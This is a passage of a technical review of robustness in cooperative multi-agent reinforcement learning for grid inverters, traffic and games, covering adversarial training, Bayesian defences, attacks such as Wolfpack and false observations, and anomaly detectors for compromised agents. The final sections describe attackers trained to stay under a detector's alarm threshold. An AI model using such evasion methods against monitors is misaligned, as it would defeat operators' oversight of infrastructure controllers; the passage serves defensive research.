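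Some of the better choices also depend on the task or on the other settings. In a standard test with a simulated running robot, switching GAE off cut the reward by about two thirds. When Li and colleagues analysed settings in combination, Leaky ReLU and switching GAE off had slightly negative effects, while a faster critic still helped. Engineers can use the table as a list of things to try, but some of the choices may not help with their task or their other settings.

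### How a shared network can harm a team

Parameter sharing is popular because the team learns faster when every agent's experience trains the same network. MAPPO's developers considered it important to the algorithm's success. But Li and colleagues found that it often reduced performance, both with and without disturbances, and they give two reasons.

Agents in different places may need different responses to the same observation. In the earlier two-inverter example, one unit of reactive power changes the local voltage measure by 0.2 at bus 1 and by 0.3 at bus 2. Acting alone, inverter 1 must absorb 0.1 units to correct an error of 0.02, while inverter 2 must absorb only 0.067. If both inverters share a network that receives only the local voltage, it gives them the same output for the same error, which is wrong for at least one of them. Adding the inverter's identity to the input can help,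 but the network then has to learn both responses.

The other reason is that agents that share one network also share its weaknesses. An observation that misleads one agent is likely to mislead any other agent that receives a similar one, much as Waymo's cars all sent requests for help during the same blackout. If each agent has its own network, an attacker may need a different false reading for each.

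Sharing did help when the agents were alike. In StarCraft battles with identical marines, MAPPO's average reward was 18.6 with a shared network and 11.6 without. For a simulated running robot whose joints do different jobs, the average reward was about 19,300 with sharing and 28,300 without. Inverters at different points on a feeder are more like the joints than the marines.

### Results for voltage and traffic

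The voltage tasks use the three benchmark networks described earlier. Smaller discount factors worked well on these tasks in combination with other settings, as they did for the robot hands. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for almost nothing, but a controller can correct the voltage now without considering the distant future. Traffic runs are about five times as long as voltage runs, and Li and colleagues recommend larger discount factors for the traffic tasks.

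The paper contradicts itself on parameter sharing in traffic. The main text lists traffic and voltage as environments whose agents need different strategies, but the appendix describes the traffic agents as alike and reports that sharing helps them. The appendix is more believable, because Li and colleagues selected traffic tasks where all agents have the same kinds of observations and actions.

This selection also removed the most realistic traffic task, a model of 28 intersections in Monaco. It left an invented five-by-five grid of intersections and two tasks in which cars follow a leader. The paper still describes the traffic environment as based on real-world data.

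A more serious problem with the environment disturbance for voltage is that it changes how the simulator scores the team, as well as physical conditions such as solar output, which varies between 70% and 130% of normal. According to the appendix, the upper voltage limit can lie anywhere between 0.705 and 1.305, and the lower limit between 0.65 and 1.25. If the simulator draws the two limits independently, the lower one is above the upper one about 41% of the time, and no controller could satisfy both. The score is the worst of 50 draws, so it would almost certainly come from one of these cases. An operator can therefore learn little from the score about the effects of changes in sunshine or demand.

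### What the gains from tuning mean

By combining the best settings for each task, Li and colleagues improved undisturbed performance by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. These percentages compare each gain with how far the default training had improved the team:

$$\text{change}=\frac{R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

If an untrained team scores 20, the default team 60 and the tuned team 80, the change is 50%, because the tuned team's extra 20 points are half of the 40 the default team gained from training. If the default team scores 22, a rise to 32 is a 500% change. Tasks in which the default team learned very little can produce huge percentages, which may be why a single setting changed robustness by up to 1,123% in one task. Li and colleagues limited the influence of extreme values on the averages. Even so,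 a 34.78% gain in robustness does not mean that voltage violations fell by a third.

Choosing the best teams by their test scores can also make the gains look larger than they are. The early-stopping rule keeps the saved version with the highest sum of undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience, and the reported results use the same scores. If a team's robustness score varied randomly during training with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 20 independent versions would typically score about 19 points above average, even though all 20 were equally good. Early stopping raised robustness by 13.62% but the other two measures by less than 3%. Selection could explain this difference if robustness scores vary the most, but a real improvement could produce the same pattern.

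A further experiment suggests that tuning has real benefits. Li and colleagues applied the settings they had chosen for the ordinary algorithms to ERNIE, a robust training method, and the three measures improved by 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96%. Because they had not chosen the settings by ERNIE's scores, luck in the selection explains less of the gain. But the tasks and disturbances were the same ones used to choose the settings, and a fully convincing test would use different disturbances.

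The scores also measure average harm, even for the learned attacks, except for the environment disturbance, which is scored by the worst result from only 50 draws. All the experiments ran in simulators, including the tasks built on real electricity data, so the comparison can help an engineer decide which teams to test further but can't show that any of them is safe on a real feeder.

### Teams that fail without a disturbance

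The two inverters that were stable alone but unstable together failed without a fault or attack. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents a method for finding failures of this kind in agents that use Q-learning. Because the agents share one reward, their estimates of future reward in the same situation should roughly agree. If one agent's estimate for its best action is 100 and another's is 20, at least one estimate is probably based on a wrong assumption about what the team will do next.

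The method adds up the differences between all pairs of agents in state s:

$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\big|Q_i^{\max}-Q_j^{\max}\big|$$

Here $Q_i^{\max}$ is agent i's estimate of the value of its best action. In the example, D is 80. A third agent whose estimate was also 100 would raise D to 160. A state has a Q-value gap if its D exceeds a threshold, which Gross and colleagues set so that about 10% of starting states have a gap.

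A tester can use the gap to skip unpromising tests. A program proposes a starting state, each agent calculates its estimates once, and the simulation runs only if there is a gap. The program can propose states at random or use a genetic algorithm, which combines and slightly changes the starting states that led to the lowest rewards so far.

Gross and colleagues tested this in four simple games, with teams of two to six agents that either shared one network or had separate ones. They defined a failure as a run whose reward falls within the lowest 5% under random testing, so random tests have a failure rate of about 5% by design. The table shows the share of executed tests that failed in four of the 16 combinations of game, team size and training:

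| Team | Random | Random with gap | Genetic | Genetic with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker guides a listener to a landmark, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Two agents cover landmarks, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Three agents cover landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight and wizard fight zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

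In the speaker game, the genetic search with the gap found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, while random testing needed 25,000 runs to find 1,250. This is a large reduction if each run takes a lot of time or computing power. Adding the gap raised the failure rate of random testing in 12 of the 16 combinations, but that of the genetic search in only eight. The gap is therefore useful in random testing, but much less reliable when added to a search that already looks for low rewards.

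### Where the gap gives no warning

In the zombie game, 85% of the failures with a shared network and 63% of those with separate networks showed no gap at any step. The agents' starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in reward, so no method that uses only those positions could have predicted much of it. Selecting tests by the gap also requires well-trained agents. In one experiment with partly trained agents that shared a network, the selected tests failed 2.7% of the time, about half the rate of random tests, because the value estimates were still poor.

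Agents can also agree and be wrong. In one landmark run, two agents with a shared network both expected a total reward of about −40, but the actual reward was −83. Their estimates differed by 4.5, about a tenth of the error they had in common. That was just enough to count as a gap, and the method would have skipped this test if the estimates had been slightly closer. Conversely, agents with different observations may have good reasons to expect different rewards. An inverter that registers an approaching cloud should expect a different reward from one still in full sun.

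A low reward also doesn't prove that coordination failed, since one agent may have acted badly. Gross and colleagues checked this by counting collisions in the landmark game. With separate networks, agents collided in 47.6% of the failed runs and 21.7% of the others, so the failures often, but not always, involved poor coordination.

Watching for gaps throughout a run would catch more failures than checking only at the start. For two agents with separate networks in the landmark game, 22% of failed runs had a gap at the start and another 59% developed one later. But a gap also appeared at some point in 38% of the runs that didn't fail. At the failure rate in that experiment, only about one alarm in eight would have come from a run that failed. For agents with a shared network, gaps were hardly more common in failed runs than in others, so an alarm would hardly have helped the operator identify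 failing runs.

The method doesn't fit most of the grid and car controllers described so far. In MAPPO, the agents usually share one critic, which estimates the value of a whole situation, so there are no separate estimates to compare. In MADDPG, each agent has its own critic, but that critic estimates the value of the whole team's combined actions, so there is no simple best value for one agent. Gross and colleagues suggest comparing MADDPG's critics on the same combined action, but this version would need a new definition of a gap and separate tests.

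## Training a team against an adversary it does not know

A designer can prepare a team for attack by training it against an adversary, but the team will rarely meet that same adversary later. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues showed how badly a team can fail under an attack it has not trained against. Their team of five agents had learned to play StarCraft with QMIX and won almost every battle against five opponents. When the researchers misled one of the agents, the team lost every battle.

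The attacker first uses reinforcement learning to find which actions by one of the five agents harm the team most, treating the other four as part of the environment. It then alters that agent's observations so that the agent chooses those actions itself. Each observation has 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the alterations added up to 8.3 on average, or less than 0.09 per number if spread evenly. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to zero. The misled agent typically walked away from its teammates, hid until they were nearly defeated and then went to meet the enemy.

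In the same paper, the team won only 3.4% of its games when one agent acted at random. A broken agent was therefore almost as damaging as one controlled by a trained attacker.

### The price of caution

Lin and colleagues suggested treating every agent as a potential adversary during training. Adversarial training usually does this by pursuing a max-min objective:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\rho}V(\pi,\rho)$$

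Here V is the team's expected return when it follows policy π and the adversary follows policy ρ. The inner part finds the most harmful adversary for each team policy, and the outer part picks the policy with the highest expected return against that adversary. In practice the adversary is a neural network trained alongside the team and, like the learned voltage attacks, may miss the true worst case.

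The objective takes no account of how likely an attack is. Suppose three inverters can follow one of two policies. In policy A, the far-end inverter absorbs most of the surplus, as in the earlier example. In policy B, all three share the task, which is less efficient but easier to sustain when one of them turns hostile. The returns are invented:

| Policy | No adversary | One hostile inverter |
|---|---|---|
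| A: rely on the far end | 100 | 20 |
| B: share the task | 80 | 60 |

Max-min training chooses B however rare attacks are, because B's return under attack is 60 and A's is 20. If q is the probability of an attack on a given day, A has an average return of 100 − 80q and B has 80 − 20q, so A is better on average whenever q is below one third. At a probability of 1%, A averages 99.2 and B 79.8, so choosing B lowers the team's average return by almost a fifth.

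That may still be the right choice, because in an average, 99 good days make up for one bad one, and no operator would accept that if a return of 20 means a blackout. But a team that recognised the hostile inverter immediately could use A on ordinary days and B under attack, and average a return of 99.6.

### A belief about each teammate

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) try to get close to this in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. (In computer science, a "Byzantine" component is one that may fail in any way, including the most harmful.) They argue that earlier methods are too cautious. M3DDPG, for example, trains each agent as if all its teammates might act against it, although an adversary is unlikely to control the whole team.

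In their model, at most one agent is compromised, and this doesn't change during a run. The adversary replaces that agent's actions completely. The other agents don't know which agent it is, or whether there is one, so each keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possibility. The team's policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_{\theta}(s)\Big]$$

where θ records which agents are compromised, $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy and H is what the agent has observed so far. A team that used the prior probability p(θ) instead would have to find one compromise between all the possibilities and keep to it. With p(θ | H), the team's behaviour can change as evidence comes in.

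The inverters show how quickly a belief can move. Suppose the probability that the far-end inverter is hostile starts at 1%, and that it then does something ten times as likely for a hostile inverter as for a normal one. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.01\times10}{0.01\times10+0.99}\approx 9\%$$

A second such action, if it is independent evidence, raises the probability to about 50%. This is above the threshold of one third, so the other two should now switch to policy B.

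An agent in operation can't calculate this belief exactly because it doesn't have the policies of all the other agents. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore train a recurrent neural network to estimate the belief from the agent's history, using correct answers from the simulator.

They prove that, as time goes to infinity, the policy with a belief does at least as well against the worst adversary as the policy without one. The proof relies on the belief eventually settling on the truth, so it gives little assurance for cars on a slip road, where a run takes 18 steps. An adversary could also behave normally until one wrong action would do the most harm, and the team would have no evidence until then.

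Li, Guo and colleagues tested their method, EIR-MAPPO, in a simple matrix game, a food-collecting game, and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. Its reward under the worst learned attack was close to the maximum in all three. Averaged over several kinds of attack, it beat the other methods by about 6% in the first two games and 25% in StarCraft. In the StarCraft replays, some teams trained with other methods followed the compromised marine away from the battle and left one teammate to face three enemies. In another case, the compromised marine advanced, two damaged marines retreated as though help had arrived, and a third, badly damaged, was left exposed and died at once.

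The choice of battle helped, though, because a team of four marines against three could lose one and still fight on equal terms. Teams that control infrastructure don't always have a spare member.

### When the adversary's aim is unknown too

EIR-MAPPO assumes that the adversary wants to do as much damage as possible, but a real one may not. Someone who manipulates an inverter to sell more power disturbs the voltage only as a side effect, and a stuck inverter has no aim at all. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) introduces BATPAL, a method that extends the Bayesian approach to adversaries with any aim.

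There are infinitely many possible aims, so the method first has to reduce them to a manageable number. It can't sort adversaries by what they want, because the team has no access to that. It sorts them by how much damage they do to a fixed team. Kazari and Dán first train an ordinary team with no adversary, called the reference team, and give each adversary a severity between 0 and 1:

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V(\pi_0,\rho)}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

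Here $V_{\max}$ is the reference team's return without an adversary, $V_{\min}$ is its return against the most harmful one, and $V(\pi_0,\rho)$ is its return against adversary $\rho$. Severity ranges from 0 to 1 and is split into K equal levels, usually four. In one StarCraft scenario, $V_{\max}$ was 15.3 and $V_{\min}$ was 4. An adversary that lowers the return to 12 therefore has a severity of (15.3 − 12) / (15.3 − 4) = 0.29, which puts it in the second level.

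The next step finds an opponent for each level, namely the adversary that does most harm to the team now in training, among those whose damage to the reference team falls within the level:

$$\min_{\rho}V(\pi,\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad l\le V(\pi_0,\rho)\le h$$

For the second level in that scenario, the limits l and h are about 9.7 and 12.5. The objective refers to the team in training and the limits refer to the reference team, so the adversary plays against each in half the simulated runs. A penalty grows without bound as the adversary approaches either end of its range. If it still ends up outside, the next update ignores the team in training and only pushes the adversary back towards its range.

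The team and its opponents then learn together. In each round, the algorithm randomly selects either a compromised agent and a severity level or no adversary. It plays the runs, trains the belief network on the true answer, and updates the team and the selected opponent. The belief now covers which agent is compromised and how severe the attack is, and each agent's policy receives it as an input.

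Sorting adversaries by severity guarantees some variety, because Kazari and Dán prove that two adversaries with very different effects on the reference team must also behave differently. But adversaries that behave differently can be equally severe. An inverter that sticks at zero and one that swings back and forth could reduce the reference team's performance by the same amount, and the team in training would then face only the one that harms it more.

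They also prove a limit on regret, the difference between a policy's return and the best possible return against the same adversary. With K levels, the regret of a policy specialised in level k is at most k/K of the range from $V_{\min}$ to $V_{\max}$. If there are four levels, the limit is a quarter of the range for the mildest adversaries. For the most severe ones it is the full range, which is no better than without any levels. The proof assumes that agents observe the full state and that each level has its own policy, whereas BATPAL trains one policy for all levels.

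### What the benchmarks showed

The main tests used two StarCraft scenarios, the food-collecting game, and a game where agents spread out to cover landmarks. The table shows the percentage of games won in the StarCraft scenario that Lin and colleagues had used. Gen-Maxmin trains against an opponent that acts harmfully half the time, and RAP trains against a group of opponents that all try to do maximum damage. MAPPO had no adversarial training. The "Known type" team trained against the particular attack and knows it is facing that attack, so its win rate is a practical upper limit.

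| Adversary | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO | Known type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| BATPAL's mildest level | 66 | 49 | 84 | 79 | 58 | 96 |
| BATPAL's most severe level | 70 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 73 |
| Trained against EIR-MAPPO | 38 | 20 | 4 | 17 | 0 | 65 |
| New: maximum damage | 72 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 | 75 |
| New: damage, but less conspicuous | 52 | 27 | 12 | 21 | 10 | 83 |
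| New: least conspicuous | 71 | 56 | 57 | 74 | 38 | 90 |

None of the methods was trained against the last three adversaries. BATPAL did best against two of them and about as well as RAP against the third (each figure comes from 250 games, so a gap of three points could be chance). This robustness did not visibly reduce its performance when there was no adversary, an advantage the Bayesian approach is meant to have over max-min training.

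The last column also suggests a different reading of Lin and colleagues' result. A team of five with one compromised agent can win about three quarters of these games even under a severe attack, if it has trained for one. The four remaining agents in the ordinary teams were strong enough but lacked practice at playing without the fifth.

Unexpectedly, BATPAL remains weak against subtle sabotage. It was only three points below the team that knew the attack when facing the two adversaries that did as much damage as they could, but 30 points below against its own mildest level and 31 below against the first of the less conspicuous new adversaries. This is probably because subtle sabotage gives the belief network little evidence. Kazari and Dán's conclusion that BATPAL has almost no regret against various unseen attacks is fair for the crude ones.

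EIR-MAPPO did far worse here than in its own paper, winning only 20% of games against an adversary trained to beat it. One reason may be that the tests by Li, Guo and colleagues gave the team a spare marine, and this scenario doesn't. Training may also have settled on an opponent much weaker than the strongest possible one. Gen-Maxmin clearly had this problem, since it won 64% of games against its own training opponent but only 1% against RAP's. The large comparison found that robustness transfers poorly between kinds of disturbance, and here it failed to transfer even between two attacks of the same kind.

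Results in other scenarios were mixed. In a StarCraft battle with ten agents on the team, BATPAL won at least 78% of games against every adversary, perhaps partly because a single agent matters less in a team of ten than in a team of five. With 11 marines, it won 29% against the adversary trained to beat EIR-MAPPO, while EIR-MAPPO won 51% and RAP 49%.

Kazari and Dán then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the belief, BATPAL's win rate against the maximum-damage newcomer fell from 72% to 33%. Surprisingly, it fell almost as far, to 34%, when the team received the true training type instead of its own estimate. A label such as "agent 3, level 4" identifies one opponent from training, and a team that had learned to trust the label completely may have responded to that opponent rather than the new one. A belief spread over several types could prevent this.

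Against the same adversary in this scenario, BATPAL won 16% of games with three levels, 72% with four and 79% with five. The theory does not predict such a jump, so a designer would have to find the right number of levels by testing.

Training also used a high prior probability of attack. All types were equally likely, so most runs had an adversary. The share would be 80% if "no adversary" counted as one of five equally likely levels. An operator who expects an attack once in ten years would therefore be installing a team trained mostly on runs with an attack. In the games this did no harm when there was no adversary, but a feeder also has clouds, faults and new customers, whose effects such a team could mistake for an attack.

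Training took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as with ordinary MAPPO, slightly longer than with the other robust methods. Several compromised agents are a bigger problem, because Kazari and Dán treat them as one combined adversary and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with team size. A team of ten has 120 possible groups of three, and a network with 38 inverters has 8,436. They trained the StarCraft team of ten for three compromised agents. Against attacks meant to do maximum damage, it won 32% of games with two agents compromised and none with three.

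Other methods limit the opponent in different ways. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) requires the adversary's policy to be a best response to some possible partner. This rules out behaviour that would make no sense with any partner, but allows agents that might cooperate well with someone else, such as a car that learned different habits of giving way. The method therefore models incompatible software well but sabotage poorly. *Fault Tolerant Multi-agent Learning With Adversarial Budget Constraints* splits the opponent into a "switcher", which chooses which agent fails and when, and an adversary, which makes the failed agent behave either at random or as harmfully as possible.

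### Attacking the agents that help

In BATPAL's main tests, one agent is compromised from the start and the rest can adapt to it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that targets this kind of adaptation. The attack disrupts one randomly chosen agent for a single step, then disrupts the agents most likely to help that agent over the next three steps.

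To choose its next targets, the attacker calculates how much value the team lost through the first attack, then estimates how much each agent's preferences between actions would shift if it learned from that loss. It then targets the agents with the largest shifts. A second network predicts upcoming states and picks a moment when the whole sequence of attacks will harm the team most. On the power line, this attacker would stop one inverter from absorbing, then attack the neighbours that were about to take over.

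The proposed defence, WALL, trains the team against this attack. The table shows the average percentage of games won across six StarCraft scenarios.

| Training | No attack | Random attack | One agent at a time | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Against random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

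ROMANCE trains against a varied set of attackers that each target one agent at a time, and the third attack column uses attackers of that type. WALL still did better than ROMANCE in that column, and under random attacks it did better than the team trained on them. This is good evidence that training against a harder opponent can help against easier ones. Random attacks were also fairly useful for training, since the team trained on them won more games against Wolfpack than ROMANCE did and took far less effort to train.

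Wolfpack is strong partly because it replaces more actions. With three follow-up targets, it replaces up to ten in four steps, while an attack on one agent at a time replaces four. But a version that chose its targets and timing at random did less damage, so the choice of helpers and timing also contributes.

The attack is also brief, and between strikes every agent follows its own policy. WALL's 93.4% is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with an agent that stays compromised. Kazari and Dán tested ROMANCE, which also trains against a limited number of strikes, in such a case. It won 97% of games without an adversary and 5% against the permanently compromised agent that did maximum damage.

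### Attackers with little access

Most of these attackers have extensive knowledge of the team or access to it. Wolfpack uses the team's own value estimates. The second step of Lin and colleagues' attack requires the parameters of the victim's neural network, or a good copy of the network. BATPAL's adversaries can train against the team without limit. An operator might hope to prevent all of these attacks by keeping the software secret.

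*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* examines attackers who can only collect and alter the observations of deployed agents, and can't read the agents' parameters or train a substitute. An intruder on the network that carries a feeder's voltage readings would be in roughly this position. The attackers aim only to make the agents disagree, so they don't need to know which action would be worst.

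The team that won 3.4% of its games is a clearer example. Making one agent act at random requires control of that agent but no knowledge of any policy. Secrecy may still be useful because it makes the subtle attacks harder, and BATPAL handled those worst.

### What can be guaranteed against false readings

EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL represent every attack as a change to an agent's actions. False readings also ultimately take effect through agents' actions, and EIR-MAPPO performed well against them in tests without having trained on them. In theory, however, they are harder to handle. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, if policies can include randomness, their game always has an equilibrium, in which neither the team nor the adversary can do better by changing its policy. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What Is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, found that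 a robust equilibrium does not always exist when the adversary alters observations.

Suppose an attacker can make a high voltage look low to an inverter, and a low voltage look high. A policy that always absorbs is the best possible when the voltage is high and the worst possible when it is low, and the reverse is true of a policy that always injects. Even with one inverter, no policy is best in both states, so a designer has to decide how much each state matters before "the most robust policy" is defined.

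Another approach is to give up on the best policy and prove something smaller about an existing one. In randomised smoothing, an agent that chooses between a fixed set of actions adds random noise to its observation many times and takes the action that its policy picks most often. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and one action comes up with a probability p above one half. Then no disturbance smaller than

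$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the choice. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared errors. With σ = 0.02 p.u. and p = 0.95, R is 0.033 p.u.

The attacks on the four-generator microgrid shifted voltage readings by up to 0.1 p.u., three times as much. More noise would raise R, but with σ = 0.1 p.u. the agent could hardly tell a normal voltage from one outside the 5% band. The guarantee also ensures only that the action stays the same, so if the smoothed policy chooses a wrong action without an attack, it will choose the same wrong action under any attack the guarantee covers.

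The guarantee gets weaker with each agent added to the team. The joint action stays the same only if every agent keeps its choice, so the smallest R among the agents limits the whole team. If each agent independently has a 90% chance of an R above 0.033 p.u. at a given step, the chance that all agents do is 81% for two agents and 1.8% for 38.

A certificate can also be wrong, because p is estimated from a limited number of noisy copies. If each agent's certificate has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 38 is wrong is about 32%. Stricter certificates correct for this and reduce R only slightly. With 1,000 copies that all lead to the same action, R falls from 2.6σ for one agent to 2.4σ for each of 38. The larger problem is that a guarantee for every action is limited by the weakest agent, even though a changed action at one small inverter might barely affect the voltage.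 A guarantee for the voltage itself would be more useful, but it would need a model of the feeder.

### From games to grids and roads

Ordinary adversarial training has already reached all three applications, as the studies of motorway merging, connected microgrids and jammed network slices showed.

The Bayesian methods EIR-MAPPO, BATPAL and WALL so far have results only from games, and Li, Guo and colleagues list traffic lights and power grids as future work. *Fault Tolerant Multi-agent Learning With Adversarial Budget Constraints* is slightly closer to real driving because it uses Traffic Junction, a simplified game in which cars have to cross without colliding.

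A sensible first test would use the smallest network in the voltage benchmark, which has six inverters. It could put one inverter under an adversary's control and count the minutes the voltage spends outside its limits, with and without the attack. Four levels per inverter would give 24 types of adversary, about as many as in the StarCraft tests. The largest network, with 38 inverters, would have 152.

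It is far from certain that the belief would work there. A StarCraft unit can see nearby teammates and notice when one walks away. An inverter relies mostly on voltages, and a rising voltage could mean either that a neighbour has stopped absorbing or that the sun has come out.

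## Agents that detect a compromised neighbour

A team that copes well with an attack may leave the operator unaware of it. Suppose an intruder takes over one of 38 inverters, and the other 37 absorb enough extra reactive power to keep the voltage within limits. The day looks ordinary from the control room. The intruder keeps the inverter and can move on to a second one, while the team has less spare capacity than anyone assumes. (BATPAL's agents do estimate which teammate is compromised, but they use the estimate only to choose their own actions.)

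Most earlier detectors for learning agents look for anomalies in an agent's own observations. That doesn't work against an intruder who controls the agent's actions, because the observations can still be genuine. Kazari and colleagues gave such a detector to the healthy teammates instead. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked run as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Against the most damaging attack, the detector reached 0.61 in one game and 0.55 in another, and it could not identify which agent was compromised.

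### Predicting a neighbour's next action

In Kazari and colleagues' own method, agents monitor their neighbours' actions. Once the team's policies are final, each agent receives a recurrent neural network for every neighbour whose actions it can observe. The network uses the observer's own history to predict the neighbour's next action as a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each part of the action varies and how the parts vary together. The researchers trained these networks on 5,000 to 20,000 runs without attacks.

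In operation, the observer compares the neighbour's real action a with the predicted density f:

$$z=\log\frac{f(a)}{\max_x f(x)}=-\tfrac12\,(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)$$

This normality score is zero if the neighbour takes the most likely action, and falls as the action moves away from it. Dividing by the peak of f allows for uncertainty, because the same distance lowers the score less when the prediction is more uncertain. Suppose an inverter sets two quantities that vary independently. If one is two standard deviations from its predicted mean and the other is at its own predicted mean, the score is −½(4 + 0) = −2.

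If the prediction is right, the expression after −½ is the sum of the squares of d standard normal variables, where d is the number of quantities in the action. This sum has mean d and variance 2d, so the score has mean −d/2 and variance d/2. These values stay the same at every step even though the predicted action changes, so the observer can judge the score by the same standard on a quiet night and at a busy noon.

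### Adding up small deviations

A single low score proves little. With d = 2, a healthy neighbour scores below −3 in about 5% of steps. The detector therefore accumulates deviations with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a standard method for detecting a shift in an average. It keeps one sum for scores that are too low and one for scores that are too high:

$$c_t^{-}=\max\Big\{0,\;c_{t-1}^{-}+\frac{m-z_t}{\sigma}-w\Big\},\qquad c_t^{+}=\max\Big\{0,\;c_{t-1}^{+}+\frac{z_t-m}{\sigma}-w\Big\}$$

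Here m and σ are the normal mean and standard deviation of the score, and w is a slack subtracted at each step. The observer raises an alarm when either sum passes a threshold.

When d = 2, m is −1 and σ is 1. With w = 0.5, each step lowers the sums by 0.5 on average while the neighbour behaves normally, so they keep returning to zero. If an attack moves the mean score to −3, each step adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the first sum on average, so it reaches a threshold of 15 in about ten steps.

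Scores that are too high count as evidence of compromise because healthy agents' actions vary. An attacker who knows the predictions could play the most likely action every time and score exactly zero. This would add 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per step to the second sum, which would reach 15 after 30 steps. The second sum works less well for agents with a single action, such as an inverter that sets only reactive power. With d = 1, it can gain at most 0.71 per step before the slack is subtracted, so with a slack of 0.75 it could never increase.

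The threshold also determines the number of false alarms. If the scores in the example were independent and the prediction exact, the first sum would pass 15 by chance about once in 70,000 steps, or once in 19 hours at one decision per second. But 38 inverters with three observers each have 114 such sums, so the operator would get a false alarm every ten minutes. Doubling the threshold to 30 doubles the detection delay to 20 steps and makes false alarms about 6,000 times rarer, or one every six weeks for the whole feeder. Real scores are not independent, so an operator would have to measure the actual rate. Dán (2025), in *From Pixels to Policies*, defines the design problem as finding the compromised agent as fast as possible, given a minimum average time between false alarms.

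### How well it works in games

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in four simulated games: five two-legged robots carry a package, three predators chase a prey, four agents with a leader hunt a fifth, and ten pistons push a ball. An adversary controls one agent and either acts at random, makes small harmful changes to each action, or follows a policy trained to minimise the team's reward. Two further attackers are also trained to keep the normality score near its usual mean. The table gives the AUC and, in brackets, the reward lost, as a share of the loss under the most damaging attack.

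| Attack | Robots | Predators | Leader | Pistons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to minimise reward | 0.996 (100%) | 0.993 (100%) | 0.995 (100%) | 0.999 (100%) |
| Random actions | 0.995 (66%) | 0.843 (91%) | 0.677 (66%) | 0.997 (18%) |
| Small harmful changes | 0.674 (32%) | 0.653 (31%) | 0.884 (27%) | 0.581 (9%) |
| Evasive, less cautious | 0.929 (89%) | 0.988 (99%) | 0.992 (90%) | 0.907 (91%) |
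| Evasive, more cautious | 0.954 (81%) | 0.968 (88%) | 0.912 (69%) | 0.876 (61%) |

The AUC was above 0.99 for the most damaging attack in every game, which supports the paper's headline claim of more than 0.95. The paper also claims that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection, which is too strong. Random actions in the leader game were hard to detect, and they cut the team's reward by almost a fifth, from 37.6 to 30.4, a loss that Kazari and colleagues call negligible.

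The detector had a very low false-alarm rate and detected the damaging attacks in fewer than five steps on average, not counting those it missed. Five steps would be a quarter of a second for the PowerNet agents, which act 20 times a second. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs with an alarm, and the runs last only 25 to 200 steps. At one decision per second, a 1% rate in 200-step runs would mean a false alarm about every five and a half hours.

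The detector had to predict how the parts of an action vary together. When Kazari and colleagues treated the parts as independent, the AUC against random actions in the predator game dropped from 0.84 to 0.53. An attacker can choose two values that are each ordinary but never normally occur together, and a detector that checks them separately can't detect the anomaly.

### An attacker who knows the detector

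*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) presented a simpler detector for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. The observer predicts a probability for each action its neighbour could take. It then divides the probability of the action taken by that of the most likely action, and the log of this ratio is the score. If it predicts that a neighbour will absorb with probability 0.7, do nothing with 0.2 and inject with 0.1, then injecting scores log(0.1/0.7), or about −1.95. The observer raises an alarm when the average score falls below a threshold. In a StarCraft battle with ten agents and games of up to 150 steps, the detector took fewer than ten steps on average to notice attacks that were not designed to evade detection.

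They then designed an attacker with full access to the predictions and thresholds. It looks for the most harmful policy whose expected score stays above the threshold, so it may still trigger an alarm in an unlucky run. To find one, they trained it by reinforcement learning on

$$r^{\lambda}=-R+\sum_{i}\lambda_i z_i$$

where R is the team's reward, $z_i$ is the score that observer i calculates, and the weights $\lambda_i$ set how cautious the attacker is. In the StarCraft and predator games, the attacker could avoid detection only by behaving more like the healthy agent, which also reduced the harm.

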